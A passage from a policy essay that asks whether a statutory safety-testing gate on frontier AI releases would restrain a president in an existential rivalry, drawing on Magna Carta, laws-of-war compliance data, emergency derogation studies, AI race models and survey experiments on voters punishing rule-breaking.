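Skeptics such as Posner and Vermeule also believe that politics restrains presidents. The disagreement is about whether a statute changes the political response. Two presidents might each release a similar model after 20 days, one in breach of a 60-day law and the other in a country with no such law. If the statute makes no difference, both will face the same reaction, which will depend on how frightened the public is and how the release turns out. If Weingast's theory is right, the president who broke the law will face a harsher reaction, because the breach gave other people a shared signal to act on. Researchers can measure this difference.

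### The conditions for self-enforcement

Writers on self-enforcing rules list the conditions in different ways, but a release gate would need at least four:

- **A clear line.** People must agree on what counts as a breach.
- **A visible breach.** The people who are supposed to respond must find out, preferably before the release.
- **Groups able to act.** Enough of them must care about the gate, have the means to resist and expect others to join them.
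- **Stakes below the penalty.** What the leader expects to gain by breaking the gate must be less than the political cost.

The history of Magna Carta, the charter that limited the power of English kings, gives these conditions some support. King John disregarded the original charter of 1215 within 90 days, and civil war followed. Later versions, ending with the charter of 1225, lasted. Leeson and Suarez (2016) argue in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* that the reissued charter met three requirements the original did not fully meet: it set clear public limits, it benefited both the king and the people who bargained with him, and it served every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

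A rule enforces itself only if the ruler also benefits from keeping it. If a promise takes away too much of a ruler's power, the ruler may risk a rebellion rather than keep it. The 1215 text of Magna Carta let a committee of 25 barons seize the king's castles if he did not correct a breach, and the reissues dropped that clause. A release gate with ruinous penalties for the president might fail similarly, because a president who expects ruin either way has little to lose by resisting.

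Leeson and Suarez also describe a charter that served too few people. In 1201 John confirmed a charter of rights for England's small Jewish community, and in 1290 Edward I broke it and expelled the Jews. No other politically important group had a stake in the charter, so nobody with enough power defended it. A release gate that mattered only to AI safety researchers would have the same weakness. However, in both examples Leeson and Suarez are interpreting events whose outcomes were already known, and historians have other explanations. One popular account attributes Magna Carta's survival to England's long experience of government by council.

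Mittal and Weingast (2013) argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. After Abraham Lincoln won the 1860 election, slaveholders saw a direct threat to their economy, and eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded. In *American Civil War Project*, Weingast draws the lesson that successful constitutions limit the stakes of politics.

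This part of the theory supports much of the skeptics' case. People may abandon rules that they think threaten something vital to them, and an existential rivalry is by definition a contest over something vital. But a president's decision depends on how much a breach would change the outcome, so a drafter who cannot make the rivalry less dangerous can still make the rule easier to obey. If each day of delay adds equally to the chance of defeat, cutting the tests from 60 days to 30 halves the risk added by waiting. Applying the gate only to the most dangerous models would also reduce how often a president is tempted to break it.

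### How rivalry weakens the conditions

A 60-day limit stays just as clear when a rival makes progress, so the condition of a clear line can still hold in a crisis. The other conditions are more likely to fail.

Secrecy makes breaches harder to see. The government has good reasons to hide what its best models can do, and the same classification rules can hide that an agency is already using an untested one. Naqvi and colleagues' model assumes that everyone can clearly observe a violation. A secret release breaks that assumption, and so does a secret legal opinion that calls the release a "research test". A law could require the testing agency to notify a few members of Congress of any early use, but they might be unable to tell the public, and the government would then avoid most of the political damage.

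Fear can also lead people to rally behind the president. Legislators who might have resisted an early release in calm times may then see resistance as disloyal, and each will expect less support from the others. Early release therefore becomes politically easier just as it appears more beneficial.

Some voters may even want to remove the check permanently. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) gives one reason voters do this in countries with weak institutions. Checks reduce what politicians can take for themselves, which also makes politicians cheaper for a well-organized elite to bribe. Voters who fear the elite more than the president may therefore prefer a president without checks. A president could make a similar case against a release gate by claiming that large AI companies control the testers and use them to hold back competitors.

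The president's most direct way to stop groups from resisting together is to divide them. The president can brief friendly legislators on the rival's progress and leave others out, so that Congress cannot agree on whether the danger is real. The president can also let some companies release early and keep the rest waiting. In *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, Ertürk describes elites as wanting the state to discipline members of their own group who break the rules, but also wanting to deter it from abusing its power. By complying or refusing together, they can make the state's threats easier or harder to carry out. AI developers share an interest in the gate because each would like the government to stop a competitor from releasing before its turn. That shared interest ends once any of them expects to be the one the president favors.

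### When the gate protects the state that wrote it

An unsafe model might harm the country that releases it. It could give attackers a way into the country's own networks, or fail while the armed forces were relying on it. The release gate's tests would then help the state survive, and a president who understood this would want to finish them even without a threat of punishment.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this trade-off. In the model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

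A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. An existential rivalry is close to e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives the other team a payoff of about s − d. Staying behind gives it s × (1 − e). The other team therefore stays behind only if

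s ≤ d / e

The leader picks the highest level of safety that keeps it in front. This level is d / e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity, or full safety if d is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Raising enmity to 1 increases that chance to 90 percent.

The original model has no release gate, but adding one is simple. Suppose an unbreakable law forces the leader to choose full safety, while the rival can still choose any safety level. If the leader's lead is still 0.1, the rival overtakes it by choosing a safety level just under 0.9.

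| Enmity | Gate on the leader? | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | Leader | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Yes | Rival | 10% | 0.45 |
| 1 | No | Leader | 90% | 0.10 |
| 1 | Yes | Rival | 10% | 0 |

At moderate enmity, the country with the gate loses the race but is still better off, because its rival can cut fewer corners and still win. At maximum enmity, the country would do better without the gate, even though it would then face a 90 percent chance of disaster. The value of a one-sided gate to the state therefore depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be, and leaders in an existential rivalry believe it would be very bad.

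Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. An intelligence report that a rival is 30 days from release could therefore make a government less careful, even if it is accurate.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and the teams cannot make agreements. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, so a country that falls behind in one round may catch up in the next. In the model, safety slows development throughout, whereas a release gate delays a finished AI system by a fixed period.

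In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. These assumptions are the usual reasons for racing, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make the race self-defeating. A rival might start a war if it expected to lose everything, a hurried developer might lose control of the system, and whoever did control it might gain enough power to undermine democracy at home.

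They conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race as long as the other holds back too. For example, a state might get 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back alone. It should then hold back whenever it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, the state would do better by racing regardless of what the other side did, so trust would not help.

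A release gate could make a state's restraint more credible, because its rival can read the law and watch whether the government obeys it. But a president may reject the argument's assumptions. Many frontier models will fall well short of superintelligence, and a government may think that releasing one early would bring a real advantage with little risk of catastrophe.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centers. If so, a state would gain less than it hopes by skipping the tests, since a sudden lead would invite an attack. This assumes that rivals can see the lead coming and can destroy it. It is doubtful that they could destroy a model whose weights already exist in many copies.

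Even when the gate serves the state, it may not serve the president. A president who faces an election next month could take credit for an early release, while an accident might not happen until a successor is in office. The president might also be more confident than the testers that the model is safe. In either case, the country would need legislators, officials and voters willing to defend the gate.

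## Statistics on whether states under threat keep legal limits

To test whether a law makes leaders hold back, researchers need data on many governments under similar pressure, some with a legal limit and some without. No such data exist for AI release gates. The nearest substitutes come from wars, where holding back can lose a state battles, and from emergencies, where governments say the normal rules no longer fit.

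### The laws of war

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow asked whether states that had ratified treaties on the conduct of war behaved better than states that had not. The dataset, which Morrow and Jo (2006) describe in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, covers twentieth-century wars between states. Each observation records how one state treated one enemy on one of nine issues, such as prisoners, chemical weapons or civilians. Germany and Britain's treatment of each other's prisoners in the Second World War therefore counts as two observations.

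*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of a later book, reports 947 observations based on historical evidence. Coders graded how serious and how frequent each state's violations of the laws of war were. States committed no reported violations in 41 percent of the observations and only minor or infrequent ones in another 32 percent. Serious violations were frequent in the remaining 27 percent.

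A simple comparison shows hardly any difference in compliance between states that had ratified the relevant treaty and states that had not. Differences appear once Morrow accounts for the issue, the type of government and the enemy's conduct. Democracies that had ratified complied more than democracies that had not, while ratification alone did little to change how other governments behaved. When both sides had ratified, each responded more strongly to the other's conduct, good or bad. Morrow concludes that much of the enforcement comes from reciprocity; for example, an army may spare its prisoners partly because the enemy holds prisoners too.

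German prison camps in the Second World War are an extreme example. Germany and its western enemies had ratified the treaties on prisoners, and about 4 percent of the western soldiers whom Germany captured died in its camps. The Soviet Union had not ratified them, and *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, reports that 57 percent of its captured soldiers died, more than three million people. Morrow attributes the gap to reciprocity. But the Nazi leadership saw the eastern war as a fight to destroy a racial and political enemy, so hatred and the stakes of the war could also explain it.

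The data have other weaknesses. Where historical evidence was missing, Morrow assigned a standard score, although the main results held when he left those cases out. The coders judged broad patterns of conduct rather than the legality of each act. The observations are less independent than their number suggests, because each world war supplies many pairs of enemies.

In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer enemy civilians than countries that had not, even among democracies or when both sides belonged to the treaty. They argue that states kill civilians when they expect it to help them win, for example by forcing an early surrender.

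The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Valentino, Huth and Croco looked only at civilians, and the treatment of civilians has the worst compliance record of any issue in Morrow's data too. Treaties may restrain the use of gas but fail to protect civilians, in which case a study that pools the issues would find some effect even if a study of civilian deaths found none.

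The studies also measure different effects. Suppose half of a state's enemies keep the rules and half break them. Without a shared treaty, the state breaks the rules against 40 percent of the enemies that keep them and 60 percent of those that don't. With a treaty, the figures are 20 and 80 percent. The state now responds much more to its enemies' conduct, but it still breaks the rules half the time. A comparison of averages would therefore show no effect, while a model like Morrow's, which includes the enemy's conduct, would show a large one.

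The finding about civilians is the more worrying one for a release gate, because it concerns something leaders did because they thought it would help them win. A president would skip the tests for the same reason.

### Suspending rights in an emergency

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that 164 states had ratified by the end of 2008, contains both absolute limits and limits that a government can suspend. Article 4 allows a derogation, meaning a formal suspension of treaty obligations, during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The government may suspend some rights, such as freedom of assembly, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must promptly tell the other members, through the UN secretary-general, which rights it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends.

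Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, some rights stay in force in any emergency, including the right to life and the bans on torture and slavery. A government can waive the others, as it might waive a release gate, but it must do so publicly. It does not have to wait, because it can suspend a right first and send the notice immediately afterward.

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, examined who uses this procedure, both in the Covenant and in similar European and American treaties. Their data for 1977 to 2007 contain 1,193 cases of a member state being in an emergency in a given year. Governments had a derogation in force in only about a fifth of these cases. Being a stable democracy roughly doubled the odds of derogating, as did having a court that could rule on the executive's actions.

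Governments with the strongest checks suspend rights most openly because, according to Hafner-Burton and colleagues, they have the most to fear from voters and judges. By sending a notice, a government tells both groups that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, which gives it some time. Critics can also check its actions against the notice. If a government says it will restrict assembly in one region for 12 months, anyone can see whether the restriction spreads or outlasts the year. An autocrat whom no court or voter can punish gains little by sending a notice. Consistent with this, stable democracies were also more likely to state which rights they were suspending and for how long.

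The time limits were less effective under severe threat. Stable democracies and countries with strong courts usually ended their derogations quickly when political violence was low, but kept them much longer when it was high. Five stable democracies with strong courts derogated for at least five years in a row: Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom. Israel's derogation had run continuously since 1991. A rivalry over AI could also last for years, and a president might renew an emergency waiver for one model after another.

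*Emergency and Escape* explains which governments give notice, not which ones obey the treaty. A government that sent no notice may have restricted nothing, or it may have broken the treaty quietly. The measure of courts is also crude because it records only whether a court has the power to review the executive, not whether judges dare to use it.

Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, came closer to measuring compliance by testing whether governments violate rights more during notified emergencies. Autocracies committed more violations, including of rights that no state may suspend under the Covenant. Democracies showed no statistically significant change.

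The finding that democracies derogate most may not hold in every kind of emergency. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during Covid-19, counts 18 notices from Guatemala and 17 from Peru, and finds that the overall pattern differs from the earlier result. One difference is that the pandemic hit nearly every country at once.

### Emergency powers in constitutions

About nine in ten national constitutions have emergency provisions. In *Emergencies* (2021), the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether these provisions save lives in natural disasters, which governments cannot stage as an excuse to take power. They scored each constitution by how much extra power it gives the executive in an emergency, for example to dissolve parliament, suspend rights or censor the press. Their main analysis covers 122 countries from 1990 to 2011.

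Among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power. An increase of one standard deviation in the score for executive power was associated with about 16 percent more deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves. However, the relationship was not significantly different when the government had declared an emergency, which is when the extra powers should matter most. Some other feature of these countries may therefore explain part of the result. Earlier studies disagree about whether emergency provisions reduce repression.

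*Emergencies* measures what emergency powers do, but not whether governments stay within them. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declared emergencies and judged 115 of them, about 13 percent, unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Governments were also more likely to act unlawfully in emergencies that Bjørnskov and colleagues traced to political turmoil than in those they traced to natural disasters. This suggests that governments are less likely to obey legal limits when their leaders' own position is in danger, but it does not isolate the effect of threats from abroad.

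The 13 percent figure leaves out governments that exceeded their powers without declaring an emergency, so it may understate how often leaders break the rules.

Emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them. An extra approval gives an impatient government one more step to skip. But earlier research by Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies when the constitution makes it easy. A waiver clause with a demanding procedure may therefore reduce the number of waivers but increase the share of leaders who ignore the procedure.

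The pandemic complicates the comparison between democracies and autocracies. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with better rule of law and in those whose constitutions had more permissive emergency provisions. This may be partly because democracies have stricter rules and courts willing to say when governments break them. But democratic governments that normally obey the law may also stop doing so in a sudden and frightening crisis, which would make a release gate less likely to bind them.

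Emergency powers can weaken democracy even when leaders use them lawfully. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to start declining under a state of emergency. For example, a democracy with a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in a normal year would have a 3.5 percent chance in an emergency. The measure of decline comes from the V-Dem Institute, which combines the judgments of thousands of country experts.

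The estimate is not very stable, since the first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent. It also rests on few events. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency* (2019), also by Lührmann and Rooney, counts 54 cases of substantial decline. Causation may also run the other way, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy have a reason to declare emergencies. The two researchers compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse.

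Most of the emergencies in these data were probably lawful, but decline often accompanied them. Hamilton's warning about emergency breaches may therefore apply to lawful waivers too. A president who legally waives one gate might still get used to governing by exception.

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that constitutional rights to form unions and political parties were associated with better protection of those rights in practice, while individual rights such as free expression and free movement were not. They argue that unions and parties have members, money, and leaders who would lose their positions if the government abolished the right. People who want to speak freely must first find one another and agree to act, which is the coordination problem in Weingast's game.

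This is another reason to expect a gate with its own testing agency to last longer than a ban without one. The evidence is indirect, though, because Chilton and Versteeg did not study governments that feared for their country's survival. Countries with powerful unions may also be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions in the first place.

### States choose their own limits

That last objection applies to nearly all of these studies. States choose which treaties to join and which rules to write, so they may accept only the limits they expect to keep, as skeptics argue they did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

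In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 50 would treat prisoners well without any treaty. Most of those 50 ratify a treaty on prisoners and most of the others stay out, but the treaty has no effect on anyone.

| | Would treat prisoners well anyway | Would not | Share that treats prisoners well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Did not ratify | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A researcher comparing the two rows would find a 60-percentage-point gap and might attribute all of it to the treaty. Statistical controls help only if they capture whatever made states ratify, and a government's private intentions are hard to measure.

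Selection can also make a rule look weaker than it is. Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe governments that join human rights treaties for the prestige and keep abusing their citizens. If many governments do this, members will look no better than outsiders, even if the treaty improves the conduct of those that join sincerely.

Aerial bombing shows how states may avoid agreeing to the limits that would hinder them most. No formal treaty on it came into force in the period Morrow studied, and democracies carried out most of the century's major bombing campaigns. Democracies that had not ratified a relevant treaty have the worst record in Morrow's data, and excluding aerial bombing shrinks the increase in their violations by about a third. Legislators could similarly pass a strict release gate for commercial AI products and exempt the military. The government would then have an excellent compliance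 record, but the law would not restrain it where it felt threatened.

In Morrow's theory, selection is also part of what makes ratification useful, because it reveals which states intend to comply and lets their enemies know what to expect. As Chilton points out, pressing reluctant states to ratify would make that signal less informative. Likewise, a rival could infer a government's intentions from a release gate only if the government had a real choice about adopting it. Even then, the government may abandon intentions formed in peacetime after a report that its rival is 30 days from release.

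### Applying the numbers to an AI rivalry

Very few of these cases involve a state's survival, since natural disasters rarely threaten it and many wars end with both states intact. In Morrow's data, states complied less when they were losing a war and when the fighting was deadlier, though both effects were smaller than the difference between issues. Extending that trend to the point where leaders expect their country to disappear would be guesswork, because compliance might fall gradually or collapse all at once.

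More data of the same kind would not solve this, because existential rivalries are rare. Suppose researchers found ten governments that had faced such a rivalry under a comparable legal limit, and all ten had obeyed the limit. Even if the cases were independent, that record would be consistent with a true breach rate as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

The laws of war also differ from a domestic gate because reciprocity enforces them. If one army uses gas, the other can use it too. A country that skips its own safety tests breaks no promise to its rival, and a rival with no gate has no restraint of its own to drop in response. The closest match to a one-sided gate in Morrow's data is a war in which only one side had ratified the relevant treaty. The two sides' combined record of compliance was worse in these wars than when both had ratified or when neither had.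 Morrow argues that a democracy bound by a treaty tends to restrain itself and so does not retaliate against an enemy that is not bound. A gate that both rivals adopted would be closer to the treaties that worked best, provided each could check that the other was running the tests.

Chemical weapons had the best compliance of the eight issues that Morrow compared, and the treatment of civilians had the worst. He attributes the difference to who is able to break the rule. Any armed soldier can kill a civilian, but soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it. An enemy attacked with gas therefore knows that the leadership chose to use it, and has a clear reason to respond.

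Launching a frontier model is also a decision for a few people at the top, at least while the developer keeps the weights secure. If they launched it before the tests were finished, everyone would know whom to blame. That accountability disappears if the government uses the model in secret.

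## Survey experiments on whether voters punish rule-breaking

Even a president whom everyone blames for an early release faces no penalty unless somebody acts on that blame. Weingast's model and other theories of self-enforcing rules depend on people who will punish a breach, and voters are the easiest of these people to study. In a survey experiment, researchers give groups of respondents slightly different descriptions of a leader's conduct and compare their answers. Because the descriptions are assigned at random, a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the difference in descriptions.

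### Audience costs

Political scientists have studied this kind of punishment mostly in international crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which either leader can back down, escalate or go to war at any moment. Backing down in public hurts a leader politically, and this damage, which Fearon called "audience costs", grows the longer the standoff lasts. These costs can make a threat more believable, because a leader who would lose support by retreating has less reason to bluff. A release gate might gain credibility in the same way if voters held the president to it.

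Audience costs are hard to measure because a voter who dislikes a president for backing down may simply have wanted a fight. An experiment can separate disapproval of the empty threat from disapproval of staying out of the conflict by comparing a president who threatens force and then stays out with one who stays out from the start. If 40 percent of respondents disapproved of the president who made the empty threat and 30 percent disapproved of the one who made no threat, the audience cost would be 10 percentage points.

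In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) ran survey experiments on empty threats and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. The costs stayed high even after Tomz accounted for respondents' own policy views. Respondents who disapproved often mentioned the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

A release gate is a government's promise to hold back. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters value consistency, they should punish a leader who acts after promising not to, as well as one who fails to carry out a threat.

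A president with a good excuse may avoid the punishment. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) describes an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs fell sharply when the president could cite new information that made backing down sensible. A report that a rival will release its model in 30 days would be an excuse of this kind.

### Broken threats in real crises

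Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any, even though they picked the cases that seemed most favorable to the theory. They found no clear case of a public that opposed using force but punished its leader for threatening it and not following through, which would have been the clearest evidence. Leaders also tended to make vague threats, which made it hard to accuse them of breaking their word.

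In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France made an unusually clear threat, giving Egypt 12 hours to pull its forces back from the Suez Canal and let British and French troops in. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields, took a small area at one end of the canal, and then gave up. British voters hardly punished Prime Minister Anthony Eden's government for backing down. Just after the cease-fire, 53 percent said they agreed with how Eden had handled the crisis, and his party increased its majority at the next election. More people had opposed an ultimatum than supported one, so many were glad to see the government abandon it.

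US President Jimmy Carter lost support during the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard blame his policy rather than a broken threat. By March 1980, 60 percent of Americans already wanted stronger action to free the hostages, before Carter first threatened military action in April.

These cases suggest that voters care more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. If this holds for AI, the reaction to an early release will depend mostly on whether people wanted the model released and how it performs. This would support Posner and Vermeule's view that politics restrains presidents and the wording of statutes adds little.

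There are two reasons for caution. Leaders who expect punishment may avoid bluffing, so audience costs could be strong yet leave few traces in the record. Voters may also take breaking a law, such as a release gate, more seriously than failing to carry out a threat, which is only a statement.

### Presidents who act without Congress

Experiments on presidential power come closer to the question of a release gate, because they vary how a president pursues a policy while holding the policy constant. Reeves and Rogowski, in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, described three invented presidential candidates to about 1,700 US adults. Some respondents read that the candidates would work with Congress to pass a bill, some read that they would "act without Congress", and some read nothing about the method. The table shows how much support each candidate lost by promising to act alone.

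| Candidate's policy | Loss compared with naming no method | Loss compared with working with Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Let veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana | 16 points | 12 points |
| Give companies new tax breaks | 5 points | 9 points |
| Send troops to Eastern Europe to deter Russia | 7 points | 3 points (not statistically significant) |

People who agreed with a candidate's policy generally reacted most strongly to the promise to act alone. This matters for deterrence because a president has already lost most of the people who oppose the policy and can be hurt only by losing supporters. A later study, *Unilateral Inaction* (Reeves and Rogowski 2022), found that respondents rated presidents worse for acting alone than for leaving things as they were, even when they shared the president's aims. A president who waited out the 60 days of testing would be leaving things as they were.

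The troop deployment is the policy most like an AI rivalry, since both involve a foreign adversary. It is also the policy for which bypassing Congress instead of passing a law made the least difference.

Christenson and Kriner (2017) ran five national survey experiments in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual* and were less optimistic about public opinion as a check. When respondents considered real examples from current politics, their party and their view of the policy almost completely outweighed constitutional concerns. Christenson (2016) concluded that the public is a "weaker and more contingent" constraint on presidents than earlier work suggested.

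The two teams may disagree because they designed their experiments differently. Reeves and Rogowski's candidates had no party, so respondents could not side with their own party. Real presidents always have a party, which makes Christenson and Kriner's results look more realistic. But Reeves and Rogowski point out that presidents probably avoid acting alone when they expect a backlash. Experiments that use real examples would then mostly cover actions that voters will tolerate, and would understate how much the public deters presidents.

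Acting without Congress is also often legal, but releasing a model in breach of a 60-day testing law would be illegal, so these experiments may understate the reaction to it. In Reeves and Rogowski's experiment, the share of respondents who thought the candidate respected the rule of law was 16 to 22 points lower when the candidate promised to act alone than when the candidate named no method. Many respondents evidently saw a legal problem even though they hadn't been told that the candidate would break a law.

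### The penalty in a real emergency

Lowande and Rogowski ran this kind of experiment during a national crisis, the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. On March 30, 2020, they surveyed more than 8,000 US adults about 11 possible emergency policies (*Executive Power in Crisis*, 2021). About half the respondents read that President Trump and Republicans in Congress had passed each policy as a law, and the rest read that Trump had signed it as an executive order.

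The method made no detectable difference to support for the policies. Its effect did not vary with local infection levels or with how worried people were about their health. The penalty that Reeves and Rogowski had found in calmer times did not appear, although respondents did not favor executive orders either.

About 36 percent of respondents also supported delaying the November elections, and 32 percent supported dissolving Congress until its members could meet safely. But only about 20 percent supported deliberately exposing healthy young people to the virus to speed up a vaccine, and 66 percent opposed it. This was the policy most like skipping safety tests, because it would have gained time by putting people at risk.

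The experiment is some of the best evidence for the skeptical view that fear weakens political checks. However, its contrast between law and executive order was fairly mild, because both versions mentioned Trump and neither described an illegal act. A pandemic also differs from a contest with a foreign state. Lowande and Rogowski note that Covid-19 did not produce the patriotic mood of a major war, when the public might defer to a president even more.

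They also found that party loyalty remained strong throughout. The emergency did not lead Trump's opponents to support his policies. In a polarized country, a president who releases a model early may therefore still face hostility from the opposition, even during a severe scare, but the president's own voters are unlikely to object.

### How few voters abandon their party

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, measured how many voters would punish a candidate from their own party for taking an undemocratic position. They asked 1,691 Americans to make 16 choices, each between two candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies, age, profession and other respects. In some choices, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor should ignore court rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

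Taking an undemocratic position lowered a candidate's average vote share by 11.7 points, from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. In contests with realistic combinations of party and policy, the loss was only 3.5 points. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate if both behaved democratically, and 54.8 percent did if their party's candidate behaved undemocratically. Only about 13 percent of those who would otherwise have supported their party's candidate therefore switched sides.

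A loss of 3.5 points could still decide a close election. A president heading for 52 percent in a two-way race would drop to 48.5 percent and lose, while one heading for 55 percent would win despite the same breach.

Graham and Svolik explain the result with a simple model. Voters care about how close each candidate's policy is to their own view, and they all dislike undemocratic conduct. Let α be the weight voters give to the policy, D the distance between the two candidates' positions, and δ the weight voters give to democratic conduct. The voters who always pick the more democratic candidate then form a band around the midpoint between the candidates, with a width of

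δ / (α × D)

Suppose policy views run from 0 to 10, the candidates stand at 4 and 6, α is 1 and δ is 4. The band is 2 wide, so everyone between 4 and 6 will vote against whichever candidate is undemocratic. If the candidates move apart to 2 and 8, the band shrinks to about 0.7. If they stay at 4 and 6 but voters care twice as much about policy, it shrinks to 1.

An existential rivalry would probably make voters care more about AI policy, which narrows the band. But the effect also depends on how far apart the parties are. If both want to stay ahead of the rival, a voter can punish a president for breaking the release gate without giving up on the race. If one party wants to race and the other wants to slow down, supporters of racing will have to choose between the policy they want and punishing a president who breaks the law.

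People do not always vote the way they answer surveys, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. On the eve of a 2017 special election for Montana's only seat in the US House of Representatives, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by absentee ballot, so the researchers could compare those votes with the ones cast on election day. Only politically moderate precincts punished the candidate by voting across party lines, while heavily partisan precincts stayed loyal to their party. The assault was not an abuse of office, but it was recent and well publicized, and many early releases would be harder for voters to notice.

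### Breaking a grave rule to save soldiers

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested whether Americans would set aside one of the most serious rules, written or unwritten, to win a war: the ban on deliberately killing civilians. Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran had attacked a US warship and Congress had declared war. The president could either invade, which would likely kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to end the war by striking an Iranian city.

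*Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that 60 percent of respondents would have approved of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians. According to *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017), however, respondents preferred the invasion to that strike, although they preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 to the invasion. Many people would thus have backed a president's choice that they would not have made themselves. A president considering an early model release may need only this kind of acceptance.

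The war in the story did not threaten the survival of the United States, so support for breaking rules might be even higher in an existential rivalry. Two other differences could lower it. Iran had struck first, and Sagan and Valentino found that belief in retribution was strongly related to support for the nuclear option. A rival that is about to release an AI model has not killed anyone. The victims in the story were also foreigners, whereas an untested model could harm the voters whose approval the president needs.

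The result also depends on how researchers ask the question. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key part of the experiment with some changes. According to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*, when respondents could answer in their own words, most rejected both options and suggested negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets. Respondents asked to think about law and ethics beforehand were much less likely to approve of striking the city.

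This favors a law that requires public debate before a release, because hearings would remind voters of the rule and of options between obeying and breaking it. For example, the government might finish the most important tests first or give the model only to people defending critical networks.

But a crisis can also change what people think the law says. In a related study, Carpenter and Montgomery found that respondents who had just considered the Iran scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal. It might therefore matter whether voters hear about the rival or the release gate first, and a president, who usually speaks first, could influence that order.

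### Legislators, courts, officials and allies

Elections come at fixed times, and a president in a final term will not face another one. Other people can respond sooner, some of whom can influence what voters think. In *Mobilizing the Public Against the President*, Christenson and Kriner (2017) used five more survey experiments to test what happens when members of Congress object to a president acting alone. Constitutional and policy objections both reduced public support across a range of policy areas. *The Specter of Supreme Court Criticism*, also by Christenson and Kriner, reports evidence from two experiments that even speculation about a legal challenge can influence opinion.

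Voters look less passive in these results than in the experiments on party loyalty, but they seem to depend on others to alert them to rule-breaking. If the president persuades leading legislators in a secret briefing that the danger is real, the public may never hear an objection. Voters can also act between elections, as Ukrainians did with their wartime protests in 2025.

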